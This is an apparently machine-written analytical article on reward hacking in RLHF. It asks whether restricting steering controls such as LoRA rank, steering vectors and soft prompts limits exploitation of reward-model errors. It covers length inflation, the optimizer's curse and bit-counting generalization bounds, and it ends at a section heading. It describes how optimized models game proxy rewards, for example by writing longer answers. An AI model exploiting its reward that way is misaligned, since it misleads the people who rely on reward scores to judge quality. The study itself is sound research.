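# Does Limiting the Number of Steering Parameters Reduce Reward Model Exploitation?

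## Reward models, steering controls and what it means to limit them

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another model. Developers train it on human or AI judgments about which of two outputs is better, then adjust a language model or an image generator so that its outputs score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the judgments and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the adjustments. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022, and it has since become a standard stage in training chat models.

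A reward model's score is an imperfect estimate of what people want. An optimizer that raises the score also amplifies the errors that inflate it, and past some point the outputs can get worse while the score keeps rising. One possible safeguard is to let the optimizer adjust only a few thousand numbers, or even one, instead of all of a model's billions of weights. Whether this reduces exploitation depends on the kind of errors in the reward model and on what else changes when the number of parameters goes down.

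### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

Training starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two responses, and mark the better one. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each response a hidden quality score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

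$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means an 88 percent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is often a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They also note that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities the same.

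In the second stage the developers optimize the language model, written $\pi$, against the finished reward model. The common objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

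The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the original. Computing it means drawing outputs from the optimized model, taking the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero when the two models produce the same distribution. A divergence of 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the outputs are typically about 400 times likelier than before.

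Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. It draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and 10 nats for sixty thousand.

Measuring how either method affects quality is hard because human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model and tracked both scores throughout. The gold score first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This later stage is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues treated the gap between the two scores as a measure of how far the optimizer had exploited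 the proxy.

### Longer answers that are no better

The most familiar way language models exploit reward models is by writing longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, against an openly available reward model for 400 steps. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the model's average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while its length-corrected win rate fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, which the researchers scored without a length correction, its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8.

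Some of that climb was presumably real improvement, but the extra words contributed nothing to it. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for long answers, the model reached 85.9 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers a little over half as long, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose to 44.1. The larger Qwen3-8B did less badly under ordinary training, as its corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose by about three points even though its answers doubled in length.

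In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had earlier measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on question answering with the WebGPT preference data, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They then sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared scores within each bin. Only 2 percent of the reward gain remained, compared with 53 percent on technical questions from Stack Exchange, so the share due to length varies a great deal with the task.

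Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length. In simulated human comparisons on the WebGPT task, the resulting model beat the starting model 56 percent of the time, against 58 percent for the model trained on the learned reward. All of these runs used LoRA at rank 16, a method described below that trains a small fraction of the parameters. Models can therefore still exploit length when far fewer parameters are trained. They ran no comparison with all weights trained, so their experiment does not show whether training fewer parameters reduced this exploitation.

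### Steering controls, from one number to all the weights

A steering control is whatever the optimizer may adjust to change a model's outputs. Its control dimension, $d$, is its number of free parameters. The counts below are for a language model that represents each token internally as a list of 4,096 numbers, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Steering control | Free parameters |
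|---|---|
| The $n$ of best-of-n | 1 |
| Strength of a fixed steering vector | 1 |
| A steering vector, every entry free | 4,096 |
| LoRA at rank 1, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8,192 |
| Soft prompt of 20 tokens | 81,920 |
| LoRA at rank 64, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 524,288 |
| LoRA at rank 1, every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B | about 3 million |
| One full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16,777,216 |
| All weights of Llama-3.1-8B | about 8 billion |

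Best-of-n fits this scheme badly. Its only setting is $n$, but it uses the reward model to choose an output separately for each prompt, so an error that affects only one prompt can still determine the output for that prompt. The other controls in the table are fixed once training ends, and the same setting applies to every prompt.

A steering vector is a constant vector that developers add to a frozen model's activations at some layer. They can let an optimizer choose all 4,096 of the vector's entries. More often they compute its direction beforehand, for example as the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts, and tune only its strength.

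A soft prompt works at the input instead, as a few artificial token vectors placed in front of the text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, learned these vectors by backpropagation while keeping the language model frozen. Each artificial token has as many parameters as one steering vector. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) gives prompt lengths from 1 to 150 tokens and reports that T5-large's performance stopped improving at 20 tokens, or about 20,000 parameters at that model's smaller width.

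LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weights themselves. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train an addition to it that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have $r \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$ parameters, where $r$ is the rank. Rank 1 gives 8,192 parameters, about 0.05 percent of the number in the full matrix, and rank 64 gives 524,288, about 3 percent. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model is unchanged at the first step. In practice, a constant factor also multiplies $BA$.

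Like a steering vector, a rank-1 update adds a multiple of a single vector to the layer's output, but the multiple depends on the input. The update becomes less restricted as its rank $r$ increases, and Hu and colleagues say that LoRA roughly becomes full fine-tuning when $r$ reaches the rank of the original matrices.

A low-rank update can still have many parameters. Rank-1 LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. A later variant, TinyLoRA, can train as few as one parameter.

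### Three limits that are easy to confuse

For controls that add a fixed combination of directions, a short formula keeps the possible restrictions apart. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the starting weights or activations and $z$ for the $d$ numbers the optimizer may set:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz, \qquad \|z\| \le \rho$$

The control dimension is $d$. The control size is how far the model may move. Here it is bounded by $\rho$, though researchers often limit the KL divergence instead. The choice of directions is the matrix $P$, whose columns determine what each free number does. Changing one of these does not change the other two.

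Common methods restrict different combinations of size, dimension and direction. Full fine-tuning with a heavy KL penalty restricts only size. LoRA restricts dimension but lets the optimizer choose the directions, since $A$ and $B$ are both trainable. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, restrict all three. They compute one direction from 50 pairs of wordy and concise solutions to mathematics problems, add it with a strength $\gamma$, and cap $\gamma$ so that the KL divergence at each token stays below a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. They put the original model first in the KL divergence, but the order makes little difference for changes this small. Where the model responds almost linearly, the cap is about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$, where $a$ is how much one unit of $\gamma$ shifts the model's output scores.

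Under this cap the reasoning became up to 67 percent shorter, with no loss of accuracy, partly because small per-token changes add up over a long answer. The result also supports a warning from Gao and colleagues that a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially with little KL divergence, and that a change unrelated to the reward can produce a large KL divergence without altering either score.

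A small dimension puts no bound on size. Consider a model that ends its answer after any given token with probability 1 percent, so that answers average 100 tokens. Let the optimizer set one number $b$, which it adds to the model's score for the end-of-answer token before the scores become probabilities. Setting $b = -2.3$ lowers the stopping probability to 0.1 percent and stretches the average answer to 1,000 tokens. At $b = -4.6$ the average is 10,000. If $q$ is the old stopping probability and $q'$ the new one, the KL divergence over a whole answer is

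$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{q'}\left[q'\log\frac{q'}{q} + (1-q')\log\frac{1-q'}{1-q}\right]$$

This gives 6.7 nats for the first setting and 95 for the second, and the value grows without limit as $b$ falls. The second is far more than the 10 nats of best-of-60,000. If the reward model adds a fixed amount for every extra token, the proxy reward also grows without limit, even though $d$ stays at 1.

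Real steering vectors behave somewhat similarly. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study the update $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is a fixed vector and $\alpha$ is the only free parameter. They prove that for a standard transformer, the next-token scores converge as $\alpha$ grows to values that depend only on $v$, not on the prompt. In experiments on eleven language models, prediction error on ordinary text rises on both sides of $\alpha = 0$ and then levels off, which fits the theory. The change at each token is therefore bounded, but by the time it reaches that bound, the model's text is unrelated to the question.

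The effect of increasing a single steering coefficient depends on the direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one steering method lengthened answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens once its coefficient reached 4 along a direction for compassion, but left length stable along a direction for honesty.

### Chance error and systematic error

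The errors of a reward model come from two sources. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $\hat r_n$ for the reward model trained on $n$ comparisons, and $r_\infty$ for the one that an unlimited supply of the same kind of comparisons would produce. Then

$$\hat r_n - r^* = (\hat r_n - r_\infty) + (r_\infty - r^*)$$

The first bracket is chance error. A few hundred annotators may by chance have favored answers with some irrelevant phrase, and a fresh sample would produce a different error. The second bracket is systematic error, which more data of the same kind does not remove.

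Length bias behaves largely like systematic error. It appears in many reward models, even when the training data has no marked preference for length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between score and length for a standard reward model whose training data contained no explicit preference for long answers. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On a set of synthetic dialogues, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

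The two kinds of error need not do the same damage. Gao and colleagues work through a case close to pure chance error, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. With normal distributions, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is illusory, but the true reward never turns downward. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn they measured mainly to another mechanism: optimization carries the outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Such a rule can come from either source of error, although a bias that every reward model of a given kind shares is the harder one to remove.

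The number of parameters should matter for chance error, because chance errors point in no particular direction and each free parameter gives the optimizer another way to align with some of them. A systematic bias may need only one direction, so for systematic error the choice of directions could matter more than their number. If a control's single parameter governs length, the optimizer can fully exploit a length bias, as the stopping-probability example shows, but it can't exploit that bias if the parameter governs something unrelated to length.

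### The question in testable form

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as true reward minus proxy reward. With the sign reversed, so that exploitation counts as positive, and with both rewards measured as gains over the starting model, the gap for a control with $d$ parameters is

$$G_d(g) = \Delta R_{\text{proxy}} - \Delta R_{\text{true}} \quad \text{at the point where } \Delta R_{\text{true}} = g$$

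The question is whether, at equal true-reward gain $g$, a smaller $d$ gives a smaller gap.

Comparisons between controls must hold the true gain equal. A control too weak to change the model has no gap, so it would look safe in a comparison after equal numbers of training steps. Matching on KL divergence is no better across different methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

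The proxy and true rewards also need a common scale. Comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point, so Gao and colleagues shifted every score to make the starting model average zero, then rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's judgments. A small control may also stop raising the true reward early. Two controls' gaps between proxy and true reward can be compared only up to the highest true gain that both reach, so an experiment has to report that peak along with the gap.

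## Statistical theory of how chance error grows with free parameters

Errors in a score can average out to zero and still mislead anyone who picks the highest score. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and attributed it to the act of selection.

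The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the disappointment for three options at increasing separations between their true values. It falls to 0.54 at a separation of one standard deviation, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. At three, the best option is chosen 98 percent of the time, so the choice rarely depends on noise.

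The more options there are, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its true value. If $n$ options have equal true values and independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ on average. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) derives this standard bound from a more general one. The bound is $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 options and $4.7\sigma$ for 60,000, while the actual averages are about $3.2\sigma$ and $4.3\sigma$. In best-of-n sampling under these assumptions, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 60,000 therefore adds only about one standard deviation of illusory reward.

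### Many parameters and a limited distance

A steering control lets the optimizer move through a continuous space instead of picking from a list. In the simplest model, both rewards are straight-line functions of the $d$ parameters $z$:

$$\Delta R_{\text{true}} = a\cdot z, \qquad \Delta R_{\text{proxy}} = (a+\varepsilon)\cdot z$$

Here $a$ is the slope of the true reward, and $\varepsilon$ contains one independent error for each parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the optimizer may move a distance of 1, the errors alone can add at most the length of $\varepsilon$ to the score. The squared length is a sum of $d$ squared errors that average $\sigma^2$ each, so the length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. This is about $3.6\sigma$ for 13 parameters and about $1{,}730\sigma$ for the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B.

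This comparison assumes that every parameter has an equally large error and that both controls move equally far. In a real LoRA, many parameters barely affect the outputs, so their errors add little. If the errors have different standard deviations $\sigma_i$, $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$ replaces $\sigma\sqrt d$. A control that may move a distance $\rho$ can gain about $\rho\sigma\sqrt d$ from error, so halving the distance reduces this gain as much as removing three quarters of the parameters.

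A fair comparison holds the true gain equal. An optimizer that follows the proxy's slope moves in the direction $a+\varepsilon$. When $d$ is large, the cross terms between $a$ and $\varepsilon$ are small, and the two gains are approximately

$$\Delta R_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\rho\,\|a\|^2}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+d\sigma^2}}, \qquad \Delta R_{\text{proxy}}-\Delta R_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\rho\, d\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+d\sigma^2}}$$

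Dividing the second by the first gives the gap at a true gain of $g$:

$$G_d(g) \approx g\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{\|a\|^2}$$

The gap grows in proportion to $d$ only if $\|a\|^2$ stays the same, and removing parameters usually reduces $\|a\|^2$ too. If developers keep 30,000 of 3 million directions at random, they keep about 1 percent of the noise and about 1 percent of $\|a\|^2$, so the ratio is unchanged. The smaller control has to move ten times as far to reach the same true gain, and it picks up the same amount of error. If the developers instead choose 30,000 directions that contain half of $\|a\|^2$, the gap falls by a factor of 50. In this model, a smaller control reduces exploitation of chance error only if its directions contain more than a proportional share of what improves the true reward.

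### Effective degrees of freedom

Language models do not respond to their parameters in straight lines, and many fitting methods have no meaningful parameter count. Statisticians therefore measure how strongly a fit follows the noise in its data. Let the observations be $y_i=\mu_i+e_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the true value and $e_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted values. Bradley Efron's 1986 definition of effective degrees of freedom is

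$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

A method that ignores the data has zero degrees of freedom, and one that reproduces all $n$ observations has $n$. Ordinary linear regression with $p$ independent predictors has $p$. According to *Degrees of Freedom* (2023), Ye extended the measure to complex modeling procedures in 1998 and called it generalized degrees of freedom.

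The definition is useful because it gives the difference between the error on the data used for fitting and the error on fresh data. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, include a short proof. The squared error on one fitted observation expands to

$$(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 = (\mu_i-\hat y_i)^2 + e_i^2 + 2e_i(\mu_i-\hat y_i)$$

The last term averages $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i)$, because the fitted value has moved toward the noise. A fresh observation has new noise that is unrelated to the fit, so its last term averages zero. The other terms have the same average in both cases. Subtracting and averaging over the $n$ observations leaves

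$$\text{fresh error} - \text{fitted error} = \frac{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}}{n}$$

The optimism of a fit is the difference between a model's average error on fresh data and its average error on the data it was fitted to. With 100 observations, 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, a correct linear model has an average squared error of 0.9 on the data it was fitted to and 1.1 on fresh data.

A penalty can lower the degrees of freedom without removing any parameters. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of the coefficients. With $p$ orthonormal predictors, it has $p/(1+\lambda)$ degrees of freedom, so 1,000 coefficients with $\lambda=9$ count as 100. Penalizing coefficient size is the statistical counterpart of limiting control size. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) shows a related effect in a portfolio problem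 with 40 free weights and 100 observations. The cost looked lower than it really was when measured on the data used to choose the weights. Some protection against errors in the data improved the true result, even though all 40 weights remained free.

Searching has the opposite effect. In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Tibshirani (2014) calculated how many degrees of freedom it adds when a method chooses which variables to use. Suppose a procedure takes 100 readings of quantities that are all zero, with noise of standard deviation 1, keeps every reading larger than 1 in absolute value, and sets the others to zero. It keeps about 32 readings on average but has about 80 degrees of freedom. The extra 48 arise because the kept readings are the ones with the most noise. In a simulated regression with 10 candidate variables, choosing the best subset left slightly fewer than three variables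 in the model but used about nine degrees of freedom.

The lasso also selects variables, but its degrees of freedom equal the average number of variables it selects. Searching for variables adds degrees of freedom, and shrinking the coefficients it keeps removes exactly as many.

Searching over many steering directions can give a one-parameter control more than one effective parameter. Tibshirani cites a formula from Ye for the effective number of parameters used in choosing the best single variable out of $n$, when the variables are orthogonal and none has a real effect. This number is the expected largest of $n$ squared standard normal draws, which is between 7 and 8 for $n=100$. In this idealized case, a developer who tries 100 steering directions against a reward model, keeps the best and tunes its strength has nominally one free parameter but effectively seven or eight.

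Janson and colleagues found a more extreme case. Two observations both have a true value of 10,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The fit must set one to zero and can match the other, so it keeps whichever is larger. A tiny change in the noise can then move both fitted values by about 10,000. In simulation, this fit with one free number had about 5,630 effective degrees of freedom, and the figure grows without limit as the true values rise. Yet the optimism is small relative to the error itself, about 11,000 against a total squared error of 100 million. Effective degrees of freedom can therefore also overstate how flexible a method is.

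The parameter count limits the degrees of freedom when the possible fits form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Varying the steering strength along one fixed direction produces such a set if the outputs respond linearly. LoRA's low-rank updates do not form a convex set, because the average of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2. Janson and colleagues prove that every closed non-convex set has some true value at which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks.

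### One parameter that fits any number of points

Even without a search over several models, a single parameter can fit as much noise as one likes. Take the family of curves $\sin(\theta x)$, where $\theta$ is the only parameter, and label each point $x$ by the sign of the curve there. Place the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any pattern of positive and negative labels, set

$$\theta = \pi\Big(1+\sum_i c_i\,10^i\Big)$$

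where $c_i$ is 1 if point $i$ should be negative and 0 if it should be positive. With three points and the pattern positive, negative, positive, this gives $\theta=101\pi$. The three angles are then $10.1\pi$, $1.01\pi$ and $0.101\pi$, whose sines have the desired signs.

The same method works for a thousand random labels, but $\theta$ then needs a thousand decimal digits, one for each label. At $x = 10^{-i}$, the higher digits add whole turns of the circle, digit $i$ decides the sign, and the lower digits are too small to change it.

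Limited precision removes this capacity. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, but 17 points have 131,072 possible patterns of labels, so a single 16-bit parameter cannot fit all of them. The same limit applies to a steering strength stored in 16 bits, however erratically the model responds to it.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

Russo and Zou's general result makes this precise. Let $I$ be the mutual information, in nats, between the noisy scores and the option that someone chooses after seeing them. It measures how much the choice depends on the noise. If each score's error is no more spread out than a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

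$$\text{average overestimate} \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

If the choice ignores the scores, $I$ is zero and so is the bias. If the choice takes $b$ bits to write down, $I$ is at most $b\ln 2$ nats, so the upward bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2b\ln 2}$. This limit is $4.7\sigma$ for one 16-bit parameter, $17\sigma$ for 13 parameters (208 bits), and about $8{,}160\sigma$ for 3 million (48 million bits).

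These limits are higher than the $3.6\sigma$ and $1{,}730\sigma$ of the straight-line model because they hold for any pattern of errors, including one as jagged as the sine example. In the straight-line model, nearby settings have nearly the same error, so the optimizer gains little by trying many of them.

The limit depends only on the total number of bits. It is the same for 13 parameters of 16 bits, 208 parameters of one bit, and one parameter of 208 bits. Reducing the number of parameters lowers the limit only if the remaining ones do not need enough extra precision to replace the lost bits.

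A choice can also carry much less information about the scores than its bits allow. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 noisy scores, only one of which had a real advantage. As that advantage grew from one to four standard deviations, the highest score came more reliably from the same option, and the bias shrank. They also tried drawing options at random, with high scores favored, instead of always choosing the highest. This always reduced the bias, but when the real advantages were of intermediate size, it also picked fewer of the truly better options.

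The KL penalty in RLHF softens the choice in much the same way. Liu and colleagues show that the model that maximizes the penalized objective gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. A larger $\tau$ makes these probabilities less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Limiting the size of the control can therefore reduce the information taken from the noise, even when every parameter is free.

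### A guarantee based on description length

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same idea to trained language models. In this kind of training a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests, so there is no learned reward model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in a set fixed beforehand satisfies

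$$R(h) \ge \hat R(h) - \Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

$R(h)$ is the expected reward on new prompts, and $\hat R(h)$ is the average reward on the $m$ training prompts, with $k$ sampled answers to each. $\Delta$ is the range of the reward, which is 1 for answers marked right or wrong. $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe the trained change to the original model. The term $2\ln C$ accounts for using a code that marks its own end, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ accounts for the chosen confidence level. The factor $1+1/\sqrt k$ accounts for the randomness of the sampled answers and approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

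The proof starts with a single model chosen before anyone sees the prompts. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average over $m$ prompts exceeds its true average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}$. Training selects a model based on the prompts, so the guarantee has to cover every model it might select. Zhu and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability among all the models and halve a model's share for each extra bit in its description. Solving for $t$ then adds $C\ln 2$ under the square root.

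For 13 parameters of 16 bits, $C$ is 208. With 7,500 prompts, $\delta=0.05$ and many answers per prompt, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{144.2+10.7+3.7}{15{,}000}}\approx 0.10$$

A model that solves 90 percent of its training problems would then solve at least about 80 percent of new ones on average. A single 16-bit parameter would lower the penalty to 0.04. For 3 million parameters, the first term rises to 33 million and the penalty to about 47, which is too large to give a useful bound on a reward between 0 and 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.10 would take about 1.7 billion prompts.

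The larger model does not necessarily overfit just because its guarantee is useless. The formula covers the worst case for how the optimizer uses the bits in its parameters, but a LoRA with 3 million parameters may store very little about individual prompts.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they trained a teacher with rank-64 LoRA, then trained a TinyLoRA student to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own outputs. The student had 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result.

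| Task | Prompts | Description of the student, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 |

The numbers take at most about two bits each. In programming and general knowledge they take less than one bit each, because over 80 percent of them round to the same value near zero.

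The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. With the table's figures, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.11 for mathematics and 0.06 for database queries. Both penalties include 0.02 because the researchers measured accuracy on a sample of only 4,096 prompts. The student for database queries has the longest description, but its penalty is smaller than the one for mathematics because it had more than five times as many prompts. Rank-1 LoRA on the same model gave no useful guarantee at any level of rounding.

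The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. Training TinyLoRA by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the guarantee by 15 percent on average. The teachers had far more parameters, but the formula does not include their size. The guarantee covers every model in the set at once, so it holds regardless of how the developers found the one they chose.

This is compatible with regression, where searching for a variable adds bits. Identifying one variable chosen from 100 takes 6.6 bits. TinyLoRA's directions come from the frozen weights and a random seed that the researchers set in advance, so identifying them takes no bits. But Zhu and colleagues tried ten rounding schemes, so they added 4 bits to identify the one they used.

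Training a teacher with many parameters leaves the search unrestricted, which matters if the reward has a loophole. A loophole with a short description, such as writing longer answers, would probably remain after the teacher is compressed into a small student.

### Which gap the guarantee covers

Both sides of the formula use the same reward function. It limits the difference between training prompts and new prompts from the same source, and it would hold equally well if a reward model with a fixed range replaced the checking program. It would then guarantee a high reward-model score on new prompts. A model that exploits a bias toward long answers on every prompt would satisfy this guarantee easily. Write $\hat R_{\text{proxy}}$ for the average proxy reward on the training prompts, and $R_{\text{proxy}}$ and $R_{\text{true}}$ for the expected rewards on new ones. The full difference has two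 parts:

$$\hat R_{\text{proxy}} - R_{\text{true}} = (\hat R_{\text{proxy}} - R_{\text{proxy}}) + (R_{\text{proxy}} - R_{\text{true}})$$

A short description limits the first part. Exploitation of the reward model is in the second, where more training prompts do not help.

Developers can also check the first part more simply, by setting aside prompts that play no role in training or choosing the model. The penalty for description length then disappears, and 7,500 such prompts give a margin of about 0.016 whether the developers trained 13 parameters or 8 billion. Checking the second part this way requires a fresh set of human judgments, which is far more expensive.

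Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, make a similar split for RLHF and derive a limit for the second part. Let $D_0$ be the distribution of prompts and answers on which developers trained the reward model, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the optimized model produces. Then

$$|R_{\text{proxy}}-R_{\text{true}}| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\|D_0)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_0}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}$$

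The first factor measures how far the optimized model has moved from the reward model's training distribution. Specifically, $1+\chi^2$ is the average, over $D_0$, of the squared ratio between new and old probabilities. The second factor is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution. Neither factor contains the number of training prompts or the number of steering parameters.

With best-of-n, the first factor can grow quickly. If the reward model learned from outputs of the same starting model and no scores are tied, the factor equals $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, which is 2.3 for ten samples and 22 for a thousand. With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the gap is 0.11 for ten samples and 1.1 for a thousand, which is larger than the whole scale.

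A control with one parameter can even make the limit infinite. In the earlier example, the model ends its answer with probability 1 percent after each token, and the optimizer may change only that probability. Once the probability falls to about 0.5 percent, which doubles the average length to 200 tokens, the squared ratios no longer have a finite average, because very long answers have become too much more likely than they were in the reward model's data. A cap on answer length would keep the limit finite, though possibly too large to be useful.

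The error can be finite even when the limit is infinite, since the reward model might score long answers correctly. But we can no longer infer this from its accuracy on ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues make the related point that a reward model can be accurate on average over its comparisons and still have a large error on the output an optimizer selects.

### When a reward model's chance error can be treated the same way

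The chance error of a reward model comes from a finite sample of comparisons, so bit counting does apply to it under some conditions. Suppose developers keep a pretrained network frozen and fit only a final layer, so the score is $\hat\eta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer. Liu and colleagues describe this as logistic regression on the differences between two summaries. With $N$ comparisons, the fitted $\hat\eta$ differs from its long-run value $\eta_\infty$ by an approximately normal error whose standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

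Each model $h$ that the steering control can produce has an average summary $\bar\phi_h$. The chance error in its gain over the starting model is

$$(\hat\eta-\eta_\infty)\cdot(\bar\phi_h-\bar\phi_0)$$

If this error has a standard deviation of at most $s$ for every model within reach, Russo and Zou's inequality limits the average illusory gain to $s\sqrt{2C\ln 2}$. With $s=0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.17 for 13 parameters of 16 bits and about 82 for 3 million such parameters. Four times as many comparisons would halve both limits. More training prompts for the language model would not change them, because the noise is in the reward model.

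The larger figure is too pessimistic for this kind of reward model. With a summary of 4,096 numbers, as in the seven-billion-parameter Llama, $\hat\eta$ contains only 4,096 errors. If these are independent and equally large, an optimizer that moves the average summary a distance of 1 can gain at most about $\sqrt{4{,}096}=64$ times the size of a single error, however many parameters the optimizer has. This ceiling does not apply when developers train all of a reward model's weights, as most do.

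The set of reachable models and the code for describing them must also be independent of the comparisons. A steering vector computed from the same preference data violates this condition because its direction already reflects some of the noise in that data. The requirement that $s$ be small for every reachable model fails when the control can move outputs far from the reward model's data, as changing the stopping probability can.

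Developers can also reduce the noise. Liu and colleagues describe averaging the scores of several reward models so that each model's errors matter less. In the straight-line model, averaging four reward models trained on separate samples of comparisons cuts $\sigma^2$ to a quarter. At equal true gain, this reduces the gap as much as removing three quarters of the parameters would if none of the useful slope were lost. Averaging helps less when the reward models are trained on the same comparisons, because they share the annotators' chance errors. It also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, such as higher scores for long answers.

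## Theory of what fewer controls change when the reward is systematically wrong

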